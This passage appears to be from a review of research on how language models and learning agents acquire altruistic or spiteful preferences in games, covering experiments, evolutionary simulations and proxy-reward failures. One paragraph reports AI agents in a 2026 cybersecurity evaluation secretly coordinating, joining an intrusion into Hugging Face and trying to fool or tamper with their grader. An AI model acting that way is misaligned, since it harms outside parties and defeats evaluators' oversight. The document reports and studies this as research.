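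The first two columns of figures show the lowest and highest rates of cooperation across the ten scales. The last two show how much more, in percentage points, a model cooperated when the prompt called it cooperative rather than selfish.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | "Cooperative" minus "selfish", no penalty above 1 | The same, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
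| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

These shifts are too large and regular to be sampling noise, but they don't look like a preference either. Grok mostly defected at the smallest stakes and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones, and GPT-5.4 Nano also became more cooperative as the stakes grew. A motive that doesn't grow with the stakes, such as a fixed dislike of betraying a partner, would produce the opposite pattern, because it would matter most when the penalties are tiny.

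The negative figures in the table are even stranger, because they mean that a model cooperated more when the prompt called it selfish. All five models did this at the smallest stakes, and Qwen and Grok did it at every scale. Han and colleagues could not establish why. The story may be the cause, since a "cooperative" suspect in an interrogation is one who helps the police, which in the usual telling of the prisoner's dilemma means betraying the partner. If so, the models were imitating familiar text, but that wouldn't explain why the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini as the stakes changed.

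Han and colleagues suggest four causes that might act together: prompt text that stays the same while the numbers change, the unusual way models process small decimals, differences in companies' training methods, and a garbled version of how people respond to stakes. Their design can't separate the effects of these causes. English was the most sensitive language for four of the five models, but comparisons between languages are risky because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told the model to maximise a reward.

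Klingborg and colleagues, however, saw no clear overall change when they multiplied their payoffs by 1,000, and Lu and colleagues raised the value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 without affecting GPT-4o. These results are compatible with Han and colleagues' data, because both experiments moved from ordinary numbers to large ones, while the biggest changes in Han and colleagues' data came at the lower end of the scale. Models seem more likely to misread payoffs when the numbers are small decimals than when the stakes are high.

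The models also responded surprisingly little to each other. In all five, a player's choice depended more on its own previous choice than on its partner's, and Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. A partner that learns by trial and error would get little reward for cooperating with such a player.

Option labels can mislead researchers as well as models. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) ran 100-round games with five small open models from 2023 to 2025. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, both with a fixed partner and with changing ones, and Falcon 7B and Gemma 7B cooperated at least 87% of the time. People in a comparable experiment cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. But the cooperative option was always "blue" and the models had to answer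 B or Y, so a model that simply preferred the letter B would have appeared highly cooperative.

### Preferences estimated from play

Researchers can't separate a model's preferences from its mistakes using a single cooperation rate. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tries to estimate both at once for the three models that Klingborg and colleagues used. The models played three dilemmas of up to five rounds each: contributing to a public good, contributing enough to avert a shared loss, and limiting their use of a common resource. The prompt disclosed the fixed rule that the partner followed, so the models' choices were less likely to result from false beliefs about the partner.

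Apart from a scaling factor, a model's estimated utility has this form:

*M*[(1 − *A*)*X* + *AY*] − *Q*|*X* − *Y*| + *VE*

Here *X* is the model's own money, *Y* is its partner's, and *E* is an environmental result that pays neither of them. *M*, *Q* and *V* are the weights on money, equality and the environment. Their absolute values add up to 1, and a negative *Q* means a preference for inequality. *A* is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's money. It corresponds to a welfare weight of α = *A*/(1 − *A*), so full altruism (α = 1) is *A* = 1/2, and the donation game's threshold of α = 1/3 is *A* = 1/4.

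A low contribution might come from selfishness, short-sightedness or a mistake. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated five other parameters alongside the weights: how reliably the model picks the highest-valued option, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one step ahead, how strong its tendency to repeat itself is, and how often it chooses at random.

Each model also took 15 standard tests of preferences, such as choosing how to divide money between itself and someone else. Ten came from earlier research and five were new. In these tests, with no instructions about what to value, all three models had an *A* of about 1/2, compared with close to zero in the games.

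The gap is large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a token put into the public good gives 0.4 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. If only the monetary payoffs matter, contributing is worthwhile when *A* is above 0.43. The models' test answers imply that they would contribute everything, but their play in the games implies that they would contribute nothing.

Poor planning can't explain the whole difference, because the difference persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan. In every game, each model's final choices earned it more money than its test answers predicted. The models also generally put less weight on the environment in the games than in the tests.

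The preferences estimated from play were the more dependable of the two. Abels and colleagues used preferences fitted to one game to predict a language model's choices in another, without any adjustment. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as assuming that the language model followed its instructions perfectly, although they were less accurate in a few cases. So language models do show some stable preferences, but without instructions these are close to plain selfishness, and the altruism in the tests does not carry over to the games.

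Instructions can produce a distortion that does carry over. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 persona profiles specifying what a model should value. Profiles that called for complete selfishness led to an average *A* of 0.05 across games and models, and those that called for caring only about the partner's money led to 0.93. Finer differences were lost, with profiles that called for a weight on money of 1/3 and of 1/2 both leading to just under 0.5. A profile that called for caring only about the environment led to a weight on it of 0.99 when the task was to avert a shared loss, but 0.42 when the task was to preserve a common resource.

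These personas worked far better than the one-line descriptions that Han and colleagues used, perhaps because they spelled out which outcomes mattered and involved no interrogation. Abels and colleagues tried only one wording for each persona, so describing the same priorities differently might produce different weights.

Further training can also give a model a chosen objective. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small set of worked examples, either from a selfish player or from *homo moralis*. The two versions then differed in situations the examples hadn't covered. Both gave approving answers about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives. But the selfish version's stated willingness to buy such a car fell when family members would be riding in it, while the *homo moralis* version gave the same answer whoever the passengers were.

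## Whether training would select for such distortions

Detailed instructions can give a language model a preference for or against helping other players. Training might also produce such a preference without anyone choosing it, much as evolution does in the externality game. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that this could happen in reinforcement learning. Their argument depends on how much of a disadvantage it is for an agent to have a separate rule for every situation.

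### The cost of thinking and the cost of extra rules

The model has fixed players, who commit to an effort in advance, and responsive players, who have a welfare weight α and reply to each opponent. If thinking doesn't lower a player's payoff, selection can settle on either kind.

Now suppose that working out a best reply slightly lowers a responsive player's payoff. With *m* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, altruists with α = 1/3 put in 0.75 each and earn 0.469 minus that reduction. A newcomer that always puts in 0.75 earns the full 0.469, so fixed players spread. Once nearly everyone is fixed at 0.75, though, hardly anyone responds to others' effort, and a newcomer that puts in only 0.688 earns 0.473. Newcomers continue to gain by putting in less until everyone is fixed at the selfish effort of 0.667. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this is the only stable outcome of a single game, however small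 the reduction.

When agents play several games, a fixed player needs a different effort for each, while a responsive player can use the same weight in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore also penalize players for each separate number in their strategy. In several simulations, this penalty was 0.002 per number and the penalty for thinking was 0.00001. With two games, a responsive player then loses 0.00201 and a fixed player with two efforts loses 0.004.

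The fixed player could save 0.002 by using one effort in both games, but would lose more than that if the games differ much. Suppose half the games have *k* = 0.5, half have *k* = −0.5, and everyone else puts in the selfish efforts of 0.667 and 0.4. The best single effort is then 0.533, which loses about 0.018 per game.

A fixed player with two efforts still has one advantage, because it can choose the effort with the highest payoff in each game, while a responsive player's single weight has to be a compromise between games. Responsive players do better only if the penalty per number outweighs this advantage.

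### A few strong games can set the preference for all

DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated ten players who played two externality games in varying proportions. In each of 30 rounds, a player usually switched to the best strategy against a randomly chosen opponent and occasionally tried a random strategy. In most experiments, the researchers set the penalty per number at about the lowest level that reliably made responsive players win. The results therefore show which weight emerges when responsive players win, but don't measure how likely they are to win.

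When games with *k* = 0.5 and *k* = −0.5 were equally common, the players became altruistic. The formulas for the externality game give the approximate weight at which no player gains by being slightly kinder or more spiteful:

| Share of games with *k* = −0.5 | Weight | Average payoff | Average payoff if all were selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.437 | 0.416 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.309 | 0.302 |
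| 90% | −0.13 | 0.186 | 0.188 |

Altruism has an advantage at equal shares because players put in more effort when *k* is positive, so more is at stake in those games. The players are then also altruistic in the games where spite would have evolved, and earn 0.162 there instead of 0.160. In the bottom row, players are spiteful even in the games that favour altruism, and earn 0.435 there instead of 0.444.

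The simulations showed the same pattern. Once the charge was high enough for responsive players to win, total payoffs were the highest for any charge if at most 70% of games had negative externalities, and nearly the lowest if 90% did. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that at 70% the weight was almost zero, so payoffs hardly changed.

A strong externality can outweigh a much more common weak one. When the two games had *k* = −0.75 and *k* = 0.05, even a small share of the first game made players spiteful, and raising that share above about 10% made little further difference. With *k* = −0.05 and *k* = 0.75, a small share of the second game made them altruistic. The weight α affects a player's effort only through the externality, so a player with the wrong weight loses very little when *k* is close to zero. The loss grows roughly with *k*², which is 225 times as large for −0.75 as for 0.05.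 If training worked like this, a few strongly competitive tasks among many almost neutral ones could make an agent spiteful in all of them.

The penalty per number had to be 100 to 200 times the penalty for thinking, which DiGiovanni and colleagues concede might look unrealistic. They reply that an agent develops the ability to reason only once, but has to learn a separate habit for every situation and recognise when to use it. Even the larger penalty is less than 1% of the average payoff in the evenly mixed case. With no penalty per number, everyone usually ended up fixed at the selfish efforts. With an intermediate one, the population swung between selfish responsive players and fixed ones.

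Penalties for complexity also weaken the argument that stable populations must be efficient. That argument relies on newcomers with a secret handshake, a more complicated strategy than a fixed effort or a single weight. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that in a single game such newcomers can't invade a population fixed at the selfish effort, and they conjecture a similar result for several games. Spite that leaves everyone worse off could then persist.

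### From evolution to gradient training

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, much as evolution makes successful types more common. Developers often penalise complicated policies, and some researchers argue that neural networks favour simple functions even without a penalty. DiGiovanni and colleagues conclude that agents trained together may develop altruism or spite, to the extent that their training tasks satisfy the model's assumptions. They add that the simulations are a better fit for agents that learn from each other during their lives than for genetic inheritance.

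Selection in their model acts on preferences, while ordinary training holds the reward fixed and adjusts behaviour. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) simulates creatures that learn from rewards while evolution shapes those rewards. When food was scarcer and moved from time to time, smaller rewards for movement evolved. In ordinary training, by contrast, a welfare weight would have to form inside the network as a by-product of learning to score well.

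Timing is a further obstacle. Suppose a network plays the externality game with *k* = 0.5 against a selfish partner, and an update would raise its effort from 0.667 to 0.727. While the partner stays at 0.667, this lowers the network's reward from 0.444 to 0.441, so training pushes the effort back down. The reward would rise to 0.446 only after the partner adapted. The network's reward includes this gain if the partner adapts within the same episode, but if the partner adapts over many later updates, an ordinary training method doesn't connect the gain with the change that caused it.

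Partners also have to know about the preference. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend this assumption with theorems showing that, under certain conditions, players who learn from repeated interaction end up with accurate beliefs about each other's preferences. If an agent meets a different anonymous partner in every episode, no partner can learn its preferences, and selfish behaviour normally does better when preferences are hidden. Many systems train without any partner, on tasks such as writing code that passes a test. No one else's payoff is at stake in these tasks, so training neither rewards nor removes concern for others.

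A penalty on each stored number may also be a poor model of simplicity in a neural network. A language model has already learned many habits from human writing before reinforcement learning starts, so one more context-specific rule might add almost no complexity. The models that were altruistic in standard tests of preferences but close to selfish in games look more like agents with separate rules than agents with one general preference.

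Developers can still select for altruism by choosing between finished models. Suppose a developer has several versions, lets each play the externality game against its own copies, and keeps the one with the highest average score. Full altruists score 0.5 and selfish agents 0.444, so the altruists win. This holds even if no agent can see what another wants, because altruists only play other altruists.

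### Selection when copies share the same luck

Selection can favour a departure from individual reward even without a partner. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies copies of an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two choices, the same one for every copy. Copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce, and the others disappear.

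Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time. A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of being rewarded, but a population of such copies dies out the first time conduct is rewarded. If a share *f* of the copies choose the task and each successful copy leaves *m* offspring, the population's long-run growth rate is

0.8 ln(*mf*) + 0.2 ln(*m*(1 − *f*))

which is highest at *f* = 0.8. Take ten generations in which the task is rewarded eight times, with *m* = 2. A population with *f* = 0.8 grows by a factor of 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or about 6.9, and one with *f* = 0.9 by only 4.4. Yet a copy in the first population makes the rewarded choice only 68% of the time, compared with 80% for one that always chooses the task.

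This advantage comes entirely from shared risk. If each copy faced its own independent draw, always choosing the task would be best. If all copies share the same draw half the time, the best share for the task is 88%.

Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in a version of this environment with 144 situations. Some networks learned to predict which choice would be rewarded, then made each choice as often as they predicted it would be. Those that kept rehearsing their whole history came close to the shares that selection favours. Other networks were trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes a network repeat its own rewarded actions. They moved towards always making the choice that was rewarded more often, which is best for a single copy but fatal for a population whose members share the same luck. Both kinds of network received the same information,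 so the comparison is direct evidence that reward-maximising training need not produce what evolution would.

How long learned conduct lasts depends on memory. The paper's idealised learner counts past rewards. After 100 experiences in which only conduct was rewarded, it takes about 100 of the opposite kind to outweigh them, but the first violation is likely within the first 12 of these. The time to a first violation grows with the square root of earlier experience, so ten times as much experience delays it roughly threefold.

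The networks showed a similar contrast. After about 139 experiences of each situation, Brennan and colleagues moved them to an environment that rewarded only the task. A predicting network that kept rehearsing its history broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 more experiences of each situation. Networks that learned only from their newest experience broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four experiences of each situation. Brennan and colleagues don't claim that the same is true of language models, but they propose an experiment to test it.

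### Proxy rewards and what they teach

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that a designer's preferences are usually too complex to specify exactly, so the agent is trained on a proxy reward that only approximates them. An agent can acquire a lasting distortion from a proxy in two ways, which need different remedies.

Suppose a company trains an assistant to play the donation game for users who care only about their own gain, but rewards it for the number of gifts it makes. The assistant learns to give even to partners who give nothing back. This is *reward misspecification*, and more training on the same reward makes the behavior worse.

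Suppose instead that the company rewards the user's true gain, but every partner in training waits to see what the assistant does and then copies it. Giving earns 2 and keeping the money earns 0, so the assistant learns to give. It might do so because it predicts the partner's reply, because it values the partner's gain, or because it always gives. All three score equally well in training. If the assistant later meets a partner that always keeps the money, the first kind keeps its money too, while the other two lose 1 each time. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system trained on a correct reward learns an aim that matches the reward only in the training situations. A preference for simplicity could make the problem worse, because always giving is the simplest rule. Training with a wider range of partners would help, because the reward would then penalise giving to those that always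 keep the money.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses rewards that work in the scenarios a designer had in mind but mislead an agent in new ones, such as unfamiliar terrain. The paper's agent treats its given reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the original scenarios, and acts cautiously where that evidence leaves the designer's aim uncertain. The experiments suggest that this can reduce harmful side effects.

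The networks in Brennan and colleagues' experiments are a small example of learned behavior failing outside training. In some situations, humans never rewarded the task, however valuable it was, so the rule was not to do it. The REINFORCE networks always followed this rule when the task's value was within the trained range, which ended at 3, but they broke it 69% to 83% of the time when the value was 6. Networks that predicted rewards broke it only 8% or 9% of the time at that value. However, one of these networks broke it 43% of the time when given an extra input that marked where the rule applied, which might have been expected to help.

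In a much larger case, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI was evaluating agents on cybersecurity tasks. Brennan and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents discovered a shared package registry and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system instead of solving the tasks. They also found agents that helped others with no benefit to themselves. Brennan and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish how the agents acquired either behaviour.

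### When the reward should differ from the goal

A reward that differs from the designer's goal isn't always a mistake. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate two jobs that reinforcement learning usually gives to one reward function, namely guiding the agent and judging the result. Their *optimal reward problem* works like this:

1. Choose a standard for judging results, such as an animal's fitness or the designer's goal.
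2. Let agents learn with different reward functions in a range of environments.
3. Pick the reward function whose agents do best on average by the chosen standard.

The reward function that wins selection can differ from the standard used to judge the agent. For example, an agent that can look only one step ahead might have a crumb worth 1 beside it and a meal worth 10 at the far end of an empty corridor. If its reward is just the value of the food, it goes for the crumb. With an added reward of 2 for entering the corridor, it goes in, sees the meal and eats it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can make up for an agent's limitations in this way. An agent that could plan the whole route would gain nothing from the bonus.

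An agent that acts alone can benefit from a distorted reward only when the distortion makes up for the agent's limited ability to plan ahead. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that keeps improving such a reward while the agent is acting.

The same search could select a welfare weight if the test environments contained partners that responded to it. The designer would then be like an owner who gives a pricing agent a fictional cost, except that the search would find the distortion even if no one understood why it works.

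A reward chosen to suit one agent's limitations may not suit a better agent. If the agent in the corridor learned to plan further ahead and still received 2 for each entry, it might earn the most reward by walking in and out forever.

### Whom an acquired distortion would serve

Suppose that training has given an agent a welfare weight, and the agent now plays the externality game for a user who cares only about their own gain. The partner is selfish. These are the true payoffs in four situations:

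| Agent's weight | Situation | User | Partner | User with a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | *k* = 0.5, partner sees the weight and responds | 0.446 | 0.465 | 0.444 |
| 1/3 | *k* = 0.5, partner's effort stays at 0.667 | 0.441 | 0.463 | 0.444 |
| 1/3 | *k* = −0.5, partner sees the weight and responds | 0.157 | 0.167 | 0.160 |
| −0.2 | *k* = 0.5, partner sees the weight and responds | 0.440 | 0.433 | 0.444 |

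The altruism helps the user only in the first situation, where the partner notices it and has a reason to work harder in return. In the second, the partner doesn't respond, so the partner gains and the user loses. In the third, the partner responds, but the task has changed and the response now hurts the user. The last row shows an agent that became spiteful in competitive games and then moved to a cooperative one, where its spite harms both sides.

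A user may still reasonably choose an imperfect agent, but *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that trusting an agent with every possible decision requires almost perfect agreement between its values and the user's. An agent with a weight of 1/3 fails this test for a selfish user, because it would give up 1 unit of the user's money to bring a stranger 4.

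For a particular kind of decision, better information can make up for different values. The altruism in the second row lowers the user's payoff by only 0.003, so an altruistic agent is still the better choice if its knowledge of the market gains the user more than that. Herrmann and colleagues add that a more capable agent also encounters different problems. It might enter high-stakes automated negotiations that its user would never have joined, where the same altruistic weight could reduce that payoff far more.
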